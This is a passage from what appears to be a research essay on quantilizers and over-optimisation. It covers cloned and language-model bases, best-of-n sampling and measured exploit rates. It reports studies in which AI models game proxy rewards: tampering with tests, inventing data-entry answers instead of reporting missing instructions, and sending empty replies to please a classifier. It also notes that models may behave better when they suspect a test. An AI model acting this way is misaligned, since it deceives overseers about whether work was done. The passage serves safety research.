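A benchmark with a random base is informative when the share of the base that succeeds honestly is comparable to q, and the share that uses exploits is smaller but still large enough to affect the results. CartPole with random networks could meet these conditions if an experimenter added a suitable exploit. About 3% of the simplest networks solve the task, so a 0.03-quantilizer with an otherwise accurate proxy would choose mostly competent ones. If another 0.3% of networks used the exploit and scored highest on the proxy, the quantilizer would use the exploit on 10% of attempts, while a maximiser that found it would use it every time.

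The corrupt-tile grid with two or four goals also qualifies, because the agent picks its destination in a single draw and can reach it reliably. Long tasks with a pass/fail reward usually do not qualify if the base picks each action at random. Mountain Car is doubtful even with random networks, at least if the experimenter wants solved-level driving, since none of the networks reached that level.

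Before building a quantilizer, an experimenter can check a task by drawing attempts from the random base and counting honest successes and exploits. If 10,000 attempts contain no honest success, the true share is probably below 0.03%, and a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks whole attempts will succeed honestly at most about 3% of the time. If the same sample contains exploits, lowering q will probably make the agent more harmful before making it competent.

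## What changes when the base is a behaviour-cloned policy?

A behaviour-cloned policy can supply unlimited attempts, like a random policy, but succeeds far more often because it has learned from people. However, a clone only estimates how its demonstrators behave. When a quantilizer uses the clone as its base, the 1/q bound is relative to the clone's behaviour, including its mistakes.

### Filter then clone, or clone then quantilize

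People use the word quantilization for two different procedures. Carey cloned only the top-scoring demonstrations. An experimenter could instead clone all the demonstrations and sample from the top-scoring fraction of the clone's outputs. The two procedures would give the same result if cloning were perfect.

Suppose a delivery robot learns from 100 recorded shifts, and its proxy reward is the number of parcels marked as delivered. No person ever marks a parcel without delivering it, but a clone does so by mistake on 2% of shifts, which earns the highest proxy reward of all. These are the invented results for q = 0.1:

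| | Fast shifts | Steady shifts | Slow shifts | False deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Clone of all demonstrations | 9.8% | 39.2% | 49% | 2% |
| Filter, then clone | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Clone, then quantilize | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

In the first procedure, the ranking happens before the clone makes any mistakes. In the second, the ranking puts the false deliveries at the top, and selection makes them ten times as likely. At q = 0.02, everything selected would be a false delivery.

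The filtered clone learns from only 10 recordings, so it may make more mistakes than a clone of all 100. In this example, it remains safer as long as it makes false deliveries on fewer than 20% of shifts.

The general limits have the same pattern. Let h be the average hidden cost of the recordings and C the highest possible cost. Let ε be the total probability that cloning moves from recorded behaviour to something else, with ε₁ for the filtered clone and ε₂ for the clone of everything. Then

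filter, then clone: expected hidden cost ≤ h/q + ε₁C

clone, then quantilize: expected hidden cost ≤ (h + ε₂C)/q.

Only the second procedure, quantilizing the clone's outputs, divides the cloning error by q, but it can also remove mistakes that score badly. If the clone dropped parcels on 2% of shifts instead of faking deliveries, quantilizing its outputs would eliminate those shifts, while the filtered clone would still drop parcels.

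### Errors that cloning adds

Some of a clone's mistakes come from its training objective. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes training a clone either by raising the probability it gives to the demonstrators' actions or by reducing the squared difference between their actions and its own.

Training a clone by maximum likelihood penalises omissions much more than additions. Giving 1% of the clone's probability to actions no one took lowers its average log probability by only about 0.01, while giving zero probability to an action someone took makes the loss infinite. Training therefore favours spreading a little probability over behaviour that the demonstrators may never show.

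The second method favours clones that take the average action. Suppose half the drivers steer left around a tree (−1) and half steer right (+1). A clone that copies this split has an average squared error of 2, because it disagrees with the driver half the time and each disagreement adds an error of 4. A clone that always drives straight ahead has an average squared error of only 1, even though it hits the tree. The paper calls the two methods theoretically equivalent and found that the second generally worked better. They are very different for a quantilizer, because the clone with the lowest squared error has no randomness and so leaves the quantilizer nothing to select from.

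A clone can also combine incompatible actions from different demonstrators. Suppose half the demonstrators drive through two left-hand gates and half through two right-hand gates, and changing sides causes a crash. A clone that receives only the current image chooses a side independently at each gate, so it crashes half the time even though its probabilities at each gate match the demonstrators'.

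Small errors accumulate in long tasks. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, 63% of 100-step attempts contain at least one. A slip may put the clone in a situation that no demonstrator encountered, where further errors are more likely. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses how far cloning and offline reinforcement learning can fall short of the best policy. Cloning's shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task, even after filtering. Offline reinforcement learning, which uses recordings and their rewards without making new attempts, can limit this growth to the square root of the length.

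A clone's probabilities may not show when a state is unfamiliar. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, cloned demonstrations of a simulated robotic hand opening a door. The clone predicted a range of actions near the demonstrated paths, but away from them the range narrowed almost to a single action. A quantilizer would have almost no choice there, and the 1/q bound would keep it close to the clone's guess.

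Rudner and colleagues studied regularised optimisation in which the penalty for departing from the clone's average action is divided by the variance of the clone's predictions. If the standard deviation shrinks to a tenth, the penalty becomes 100 times as large. It then pulls the agent towards the clone's poor guesses and makes training slow and unstable. Replacing the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, led to much better results on movement and hand-control tasks. But a more uncertain clone also puts more probability on actions the demonstrators would never take, which can help an agent find exploits.

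### The averaged actions in Hopper

Carey's Hopper agents show how a clone can take actions that were unavailable to its demonstrators. The players used six keys to push each of three joints with a force of −1, 0 or +1, making 27 possible combinations. Carey trained three networks to predict these choices. During play, the agents applied the expected value of the predicted force to each joint. For example, if a network gave −1, 0 and +1 probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the joint received a force of 0.3, which no player could have applied.

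The Hopper agents apply forces that don't appear in the demonstrations, so the guarantee for the selected demonstrations doesn't extend to these agents. The agents also always apply the same force in the same situation, whereas a quantilizer samples its actions.

Sampling from the three networks would not have fully solved the problem. If half the players pushed the hip forward and the knee back, and the other half did the reverse, networks that sample each joint's movement separately would half the time produce a combination that no player used.

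Averaging could have helped, since the simulator accepts intermediate forces, and smoother movements may keep the robot upright longer. The imitator also averaged its actions, so its comparison with the quantilizers was fair in this respect. The success at q = 0.01 is evidence that filtering can improve a clone, but it doesn't test the 1/q bound. Running the same networks with sampled forces would show how much of the result depends on averaging.

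### Selecting whole attempts or single steps

A clone can produce attempts that nobody recorded. At q = 0.001, the agent would keep about one of the 901 Mountain Car recordings, but a clone could generate 100,000 attempts, of which the agent would keep 100. New attempts can also start from the car's current position. To rank complete attempts, however, the agent has to try them in a simulator. Selecting one action at a time avoids this, because the agent needs only an estimate of the reward each action will lead to.

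Quantilizing each step separately is convenient but gives a much weaker bound, because the factors of 1/q multiply. Over T steps, an outcome can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it is under the clone, or about a million times for q = 0.5 and T = 20. An exploit that the clone completes once in two million attempts could then occur on about half of the agent's attempts. This extreme case requires the exploit's next action to rank in the top half at every step, which is plausible if the estimates of future reward already account for the exploit.

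| Steps | Largest total factor with q = 0.5 at each step | q at each step for a total factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 1 million | 0.89 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 0.98 |

An agent that quantilizes at each of 100 steps can discard only about 2% of the clone's probability per step if it is to match the bound of a single 0.1-quantilizer. Such mild selection may not improve performance much.

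Quantilal control, an extension of quantilizing to whole policies, limits the total departure directly. It assumes that the hidden cost depends on the situations an agent visits and that the base's average cost has a known limit. In the worst case, all of that cost falls on the situation whose share of visits the agent has increased most. The quantilal policy therefore maximises

average proxy reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's visits to the base's visits),

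where η is the limit on the base's average cost, and later visits count for less. The formula resembles the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues but uses the largest ratio instead of an average.

If an agent could choose any mix of situations, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer over them. But real agents have to move from one situation to another, so some mixes are impossible. When there are finitely many situations and the designer knows how actions lead from one to the next, linear programming can find a solution efficiently. When the base is a clone, the designer can run it to estimate how often it visits each situation.

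The result can be sensitive to η. Suppose the base spends 1% of its time in an exploit worth 10 and 99% in an honest situation worth 5, and the agent can divide its time freely. Each extra percentage point in the exploit adds 0.05 to the reward and 1 to the ratio. The agent therefore copies the base if η is above 0.05 and spends all its time on the exploit if η is below that.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

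Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an agent can stay close to a learned imitator while doing things its demonstrators never would. They analyse optimisation regularised by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the agent's behaviour, of the logarithm of the agent's probability for that behaviour divided by the imitator's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

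An agent can stay close to the imitator and still be far from the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators never do X and the imitator does it 1% of the time. The divergence of the demonstrators from the imitator is 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the demonstrators because it sometimes does X.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, an idealised predictor that averages over all computable hypotheses about the demonstrators. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and hypotheses that predict well gain weight. They prove the theorem by taking any hypothesis and adding an exception under which the demonstrators start maximising reward after some event that has never happened before. Until that event occurs, the original and altered hypotheses make identical predictions, so the data cannot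 change their relative weights.

The exception makes the hypothesis longer, and each extra bit halves its initial weight. If describing the exception takes 20 bits, the imitator assigns maximising behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million once the event occurs. Switching to that behaviour therefore adds at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, to an agent's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour continues.

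More demonstrations help very little. They rule out only exceptions triggered by events that have already occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extremely slowly.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to quantilizers, because a KL limit restricts only an average, while the 1/q bound limits the probability of every outcome. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of at most 2.3 nats from its base. If it selects whole attempts and the base has a one-in-a-million chance of using an exploit, the quantilizer uses it on at most 0.001% of attempts. An optimiser with a KL limit of 2.3 nats could use the same exploit on about 20% of attempts, because behaving like the base the rest of the time keeps its average divergence within the limit.

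A quantilizer that selects at every step with q = 0.5 can at most double the probability of each action. If an exploit begins with a single one-in-a-million action, the chance of that action rises to at most two in a million. But selection can overcome nearly all of the same improbability when it is spread over 20 steps, because 20 doublings multiply the probability by about a million.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. The base was another copy of the original Mixtral, and the agent's design guaranteed that its total divergence from this base stayed within 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

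The agents learned to send empty replies. The student often responded with silence too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the base also predicted more silence, so continuing added little divergence. With 20 nats of divergence, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more scored replies into the conversation.

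A budget of 10 nats corresponds to making something roughly 22,000 times as likely as under the base. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the data than from the model trained on it, though they did not measure this directly.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and chose the original model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7%. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure total divergence.

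The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small amount of divergence to switch an imitator to simple, unwanted behaviour. It does not show that the best-scoring policies are usually simple, which the theory also depends on. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian imitator, and the divergence budgets were very large for a quantilizer, which would need q of about 0.00005 to reach 10 nats.

### An imitator that asks for help

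Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrators that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of those hypotheses. If one hypothesis gives left and right 50% each, and another gives left 0% and right 100%, the imitator goes left 0% of the time, goes right 50% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 50%.

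If the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A limit on divergence from this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrators. The 1/q bound would carry over too, because an agent that gives each action at most 1/q times the imitator's probability also gives it at most 1/q times the demonstrators' probability.

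The exact method cannot be computed in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a group of models, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The agent also needs people available to help, although the theory shows that the chance of it asking for help falls towards zero over time.

One online commenter objected that the approach in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if a designer can extrapolate rewards to a new situation, it should also be possible to extrapolate normal behaviour. They disagreed about whether judgments of results extend further than examples of conduct. For example, a person can recognise that a cure for malaria is good even if the steps leading to it are unlike anything a person would do. Cohen and colleagues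 accept part of the objection, since they expect their method to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a different protection. Its Bayesian agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a very large negative reward as possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes averse to new schemes because it has much more to lose than to gain.

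### Results from cloning only the best recordings

Offline reinforcement learning provides the closest comparisons between human and cloned data. *D4RL* (2020), long the field's most widely used benchmark, has "human" and "cloned" datasets for simulated robotic-hand tasks. The human dataset has 25 demonstrations per task, according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The cloned dataset combines 2,500 attempts by a cloned policy with the human demonstrations, duplicated until there are also 2,500 of them.

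The "cloned" data is therefore half human. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the clones could not complete the tasks, so their data alone would have been hard to learn from. The mixture is a misleading base for a quantilizer. Each human demonstration appears about 100 times, so the top 10% could consist entirely of copies of five demonstrations.

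*CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022) compares policies cloned from all the recordings with policies cloned from the top 10% by reward. The next table gives scores averaged over four training runs, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. In the pen task, a robotic hand turns a pen, and in the other tasks a simulated robot moves forward.

| Data | Clone of all | Clone of top 10% |
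|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 71.0 | 27.0 |
| Pen, half human and half cloned | 51.9 | 46.7 |
| Pen, trained expert agent | 109.7 | 115.0 |
| Hopper, from an agent's training | 29.8 | 70.4 |
| Walker, from an agent's training | 21.8 | 54.4 |
| HalfCheetah, from an agent's training | 35.7 | 23.6 |

Filtering the human pen data leaves only two or three demonstrations, which probably explains the large drop. The smaller drop for the mixed data is within the variation between runs. On the other three hand tasks, both clones scored close to zero with human or mixed data, so we can learn almost nothing about selection from those tasks. Filtering helped most on Hopper and Walker, where the recordings include attempts from different stages of an agent's training and so vary widely in quality.

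Different implementations can produce considerably different scores. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites 40.6 for filtered cloning on the same type of HalfCheetah data for which *CORL* gives 23.6. It also suggests that the best 10% of a poor dataset can still be too varied for simple imitation.

Filtering did not help on a real robot either. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) reports scores for clones trained on the best 90% of attempts at reaching, sliding and lifting, and on the best 50%, 70% and 90% of attempts at picking up and placing an object. All six scores were lower than those of clones trained on every attempt, although each difference was small compared with the variation in scores. For example, the score for picking and placing fell from 0.818 to 0.723 when clones were trained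 on only the best half.

Like the robomimic results, the theory in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) suggests that the cause is the useful information lost when filtering discards weaker attempts. Filtered cloning also needs high-scoring attempts to cover every situation the agent may meet.

These benchmarks use the same reward to rank recordings and to score agents, so they can test whether selection makes a clone more competent, but not whether it protects the agent from a flawed proxy.

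The source of the recordings also matters in newer datasets. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, used Minari, a maintained collection that includes new versions of the *D4RL* datasets. They tuned ten methods, five of which could also play Atari games. On Atari, where the recordings came from trained agents, filtered cloning came first and ordinary cloning second. On the seven human datasets, filtered cloning came fourth by the average of the middle half of scores.

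The two top-ranked methods on human data address known errors in behaviour cloning. ACT, which ranked first, predicts several actions at once, so small mistakes accumulate less. VQ-BeT, which ranked second, can represent several distinct ways of acting without averaging them. ACT also ranked first overall on tasks with continuous actions, so its success is not specific to human data.

Omi and colleagues also compared how the ten methods ranked on human, cloned, scripted and other kinds of recordings. On a measure where 1 means two rankings match and values close to 0 mean they are unrelated, agreement between sources averaged about 0.17, lower than the 0.26 for random groups of datasets of the same sizes. A method's rank with one source is therefore a poor guide to its rank with another. Only four of the datasets contained cloned behaviour, so the results for that source are uncertain.

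## What happens when the base is a pretrained language model?

A pretrained language model is also a kind of cloned policy, since most of its training text comes from people. But that text covers almost every subject, and very little of it records someone doing the benchmark task.

### Three bases with the same name

"Language model" can mean three bases. A raw pretrained model has learned only to continue text. A fine-tuned model has also been trained on example responses, written by people or by another model. A reinforcement-trained model has then been trained further to make rewarded responses more likely. The chat and reasoning models that companies release are usually reinforcement-trained.

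Reinforcement learning already optimises a proxy reward, so a quantilizer built on the trained model applies a second round of selection. The 1/q bound limits only the increase from the second round. If training made an exploit 50 times as common and a 0.1-quantilizer then makes it ten times more common, the exploit is 500 times as common as in the model before reinforcement learning.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how reinforcement learning for reasoning changes exploit rates. They built eight test settings, including programming, data entry, customer service and sales, and compared four pairs of open models. One model in each pair was the other after this training. The trained model exploited more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301%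 in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to reach the exploit. The increase was smallest in the OLMo pair, whose earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by two models trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning examples may therefore pass on the effects of another model's reinforcement learning.

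### Written behaviour and actual behaviour

MIRI suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. A raw model's probabilities depend instead on how often people write about things, which is probably quite different. For example, one player may find a bug in a racing game and thousands may write about it, while nobody writes about millions of ordinary races. Text therefore probably over-represents tricks, disasters and fiction, and under-represents routine precautions such as checking an address or stopping when something looks wrong. Published solutions also outnumber published failures, so a model may solve common problems more often than a typical person would.

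The prompt determines which kind of writing the model continues, so changing the prompt changes the base. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added instructions that forbade the specific exploit in each setting. Exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, and they fell almost to zero in the sales setting. For a quantilizer, such instructions lower p without requiring a larger q. However, the designer has to know about the exploit to forbid it.

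A set of human recordings may contain no exploits, but as Wahi points out, a standard language model gives some probability to every permitted text of finite length, unless the sampling procedure excludes it. The risk from exploits therefore depends on how small their total probability is compared with q.

### Best-of-n as a rough quantilizer

Developers commonly use best-of-n sampling to choose among a language model's outputs. This resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and both can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base (ten times for best-of-10 or a 0.1-quantilizer). The bound holds for best-of-n because the system can return an output a only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n × D(a), where D(a) is the output's base probability.

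The two methods spread their probability differently below that limit. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give an exact formula for outputs that never tie. If a fraction u of the base scores lower than an output, best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by

n × u^(n−1).

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes best-of-n as a reweighting of the base. Best-of-10 multiplies an output's base probability by about 0.02 at the median reward, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 10 at the very top. A 0.1-quantilizer multiplies the probability of each output in the top tenth by 10 and of every other output by zero. Best-of-10 takes about 35% of its outputs from below the top tenth.

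Those weaker outputs dilute the exploits. If exploits have the highest scores and total probability p, best-of-n returns one whenever at least one appears among the draws, so its exploit share is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 5% and n = 10, this probability is 40% for best-of-n, compared with 50% for the 0.1-quantilizer. Best-of-n also stays closer to the base in KL divergence. Wahi cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that best-of-n's divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.40 nats for n = 10. The 0.1-quantilizer's divergence is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats.

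| Agent | Exploit share, p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% | Average score percentile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10% | 50% | 100% | 95th | 2.30 |
| Best-of-10 | 10% | 40% | 89% | 91st | 1.40 |
| Best-of-19 | 17% | 62% | 99% | 95th | 2.00 |

Best-of-10 looks safer than the 0.1-quantilizer partly because it selects less strongly. Best-of-19 reaches the same average percentile as the quantilizer, but it exploits on 62% of attempts when p = 5%. A benchmark that uses best-of-n in place of a quantilizer can therefore make either method look safer, depending on whether the experimenter matches the two methods on probability limits or on average scores.

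An experimenter can also run a quantilizer directly. For q = 0.1, drawing 1,000 responses and returning one of the top 100 at random is nearly exact. Drawing 20 and returning one of the top two at random gives an exploit share of 45% when p = 5%. Drawing ten and returning the top one is best-of-10, so best-of-n is the version of this procedure with the fewest samples.

### How often do recent models exploit without selection?

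Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested commercial models from several companies. They did not select among the models' responses, so the results are estimates of p. Every model exploited some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest overall rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models date from 2025, and rates for later ones may differ.

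In the data-entry setting, the instructions for one task were missing, and an automatic check tested only whether every task had an answer in the right format. A model counted as exploiting the check if it made up an answer without reporting the missing instructions. When the prompt allowed models to skip a task they could not solve, Grok 4's exploitation rate fell to 7% and every other model's fell below 3%.

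Even exploit rates this low allow only weak selection. If exploits score highest, q must be at least ten times p to keep them to 10% of a quantilizer's attempts. The next table gives this minimum q and the largest n for which best-of-n meets the same target.

| Base's exploit share p | Smallest q | Largest n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 105 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3% | 0.3 | 3 |
| 7% | 0.7 | 1 |

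When 7% of the base model's responses are exploits (p = 7%), choosing the better of two responses already leads to exploits on 13.5% of attempts. These limits apply to one setting at a time, so a designer who uses the same q everywhere has to choose it based on the setting with the highest exploit share.

The programming settings are especially hard for a quantilizer because each problem has one incorrect test, so only exploits can pass every test. A small enough q therefore selects only exploits, however rare they are. A designer could avoid this by giving full marks to a response that correctly reports the faulty test. In the data-entry setting, an answer that reports the missing instructions can still pass the check if it is in the right format.

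The estimate of p also depends on how the experimenter runs the model. All models with adjustable reasoning exploited more often at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. Models also occasionally wrote that they might be in a test. If they behave better when they suspect a test, the measured p is lower than p in ordinary use.

### Countdown-Code: the same base with and without maximisation

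*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how exploits pass from one model to another. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in a small program that comes with a test. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the answer solves the original puzzle. A model can earn the proxy reward by tampering with the test or the puzzle.

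The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, the teacher model, and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these (187) were exploits, which the teacher occasionally produced when it failed to solve the problem correctly. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on the filtered solutions and trained them further with reinforcement learning, using the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting.

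Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to exploit during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the other six started with exploit rates near zero, but several learned to exploit within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training and passed 96% in the final evaluation. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

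Khalifa and colleagues kept only the teacher's solutions that passed, which amounts to quantilizing the teacher with a pass/fail proxy, though they do not mention quantilizers. The filter kept about 97.5% of the solutions, so q is about 0.975. Since all passing solutions tie, any smaller q would leave the same mix of exploits and honest solutions under the proportional rule. Fine-tuning then clones the selected solutions, as Carey did with human recordings. On this reading, the study comes close to comparing a quantilizer with a maximiser that starts from that quantilizer.

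The clone's exploit rate was close to zero, compared with over 96% for the worst maximisers. But the filter contributed almost nothing to the clone's safety, because it removed only about 400 failures and left the exploit share almost unchanged, at about 1.2%. An imitator trained on all 16,000 solutions would probably have behaved much the same, though the researchers did not train one.

In a control run, the researchers removed the 187 exploits before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. The maximiser's exploit rate then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method they compared. A quantilizer would have had no visible safety advantage over this maximiser. To remove the exploits, the researchers had to check every solution against the true reward once.

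The researchers also tested whether the proportion of exploits matters separately from the amount of data. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. These are the approximate exploit rates where training levelled off:

| Model | 5% exploits | 10% or 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
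| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

A larger proportion made exploitation begin earlier in all three models and raised the final rate in the two Qwen models. For comparison, a perfect clone of the 5% data would exploit on 5% of attempts, and a quantilizer that selected the clone's passing responses would do the same at any q.

Qwen2.5-3B was one of the two models that learned to exploit without fine-tuning, reaching an exploitation rate of about 60%. After fine-tuning on the 5% data, its rate was 19%. This suggests that mostly honest examples can reduce exploitation, perhaps by making honest success more common, though the two training runs may have differed in other ways.

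Khalifa and colleagues then tested the models on HumanEval, the programming problems that Iyengar also used. They counted exploits as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. This is p/(p + g), the exploit share of a pass/fail quantilizer at small q. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the puzzles raised it from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. A quantilizer built on either trained model would exploit about ten times as often as one built on the original. These rates are less certain than those for the puzzles because a language model judged which solutions were exploits, and its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

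Another result suggests an easy way to improve quantilizers. The researchers reduced the reward for exploits by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 during reinforcement learning, and larger penalties worked better. Any of these penalties would rank exploits below honest passes, so a quantilizer would never exploit if honest passes had a probability of at least q. Applying the penalty requires detecting exploits, which in this task only means checking for changes to the files.

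### When does more selection stop helping?

Most research on over-optimisation in language models uses a reward model, a network that scores responses, as the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. Its scores counted as the true reward, and its preference labels were used to train the proxy reward models. As optimisation against a proxy moved the language model away from its base, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the two, then fell.

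Gao and colleagues also compared language models of different sizes. Larger models performed better overall but gained less from optimisation. The gold reward peaked at a very similar divergence across sizes, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards was also very similar. If this carries over to quantilizers, a better base reduces the gain from selection but has little effect on the best q. Best-of-n improved and over-optimised at a lower divergence than reinforcement learning, so a safe divergence for one method may not be safe for the other.

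Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this relationship. They prove that the average gain in true reward over the base is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2sM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and s is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of roughly log(sM), more selection cannot raise this limit. The researchers tested the predicted pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons of responses from a small Qwen model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

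For a quantilizer, K = log(1/q), so the formula limits the gain to 2.1 standard deviations at q = 0.1, 3.0 at q = 0.01 and 3.7 at q = 0.001. Each of these reductions in q adds less than one standard deviation to the possible gain but makes rare exploits up to ten times as common. Aouad and colleagues assume that true rewards are normally distributed and that preferences are based on the true reward itself. Their limit therefore covers a proxy that is inaccurate because it has too little data, but not judges who consistently prefer the wrong responses.

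Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and tested a proxy that equalled the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Under best-of-n, true reward rose and then fell as n grew. Their remedy was soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. When the faulty region was the top 5% and n was about 50 or more, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Finding that setting requires true rewards for a sample of responses.

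Their search method relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for those in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.41 at n = 1, 0.63 at n = 3, 0.29 at n = 25 and 0.63 again at n = 100. An experimenter who stopped at the first peak would miss the later rise, and one who tested only n = 3 and n = 100 would miss the fall between them.

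Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the usual rise and fall through coverage, which measures how well the base represents good responses. Take some good policy as a target. Its coverage number C is the ratio of its probability for a response to the base's, averaged over the target's own responses, so a lower C means better coverage. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the base's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

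C/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include good responses, and the second term grows because they are also more likely to include overrated ones. The best n is therefore larger when the proxy is more accurate and when the base rarely produces good responses.

A similar calculation applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer makes any output at most 1/q times as likely as the base does, so its average proxy error is at most ε/√q. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, this bound is 0.2 at q = 0.25 and 0.32 at q = 0.1. At q = 0.01 it reaches 1, the full range of rewards, and no longer rules out any error.

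Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n with n = 8,192, which has the same probability limit as a quantilizer with q of about 0.0001. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as the base and four reward models of different sizes as the proxies. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH).

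| Task | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion) | Llama (3 billion) | Armo (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

Even this much selection helped in ten of the twelve cases, and the loss on MMLU is about as large as its margin of error. With the base and n fixed, changing the proxy turned a loss on GSM8K into a clear gain. A benchmark that uses only a strong reward model may therefore contain no over-optimisation for a quantilizer to prevent.

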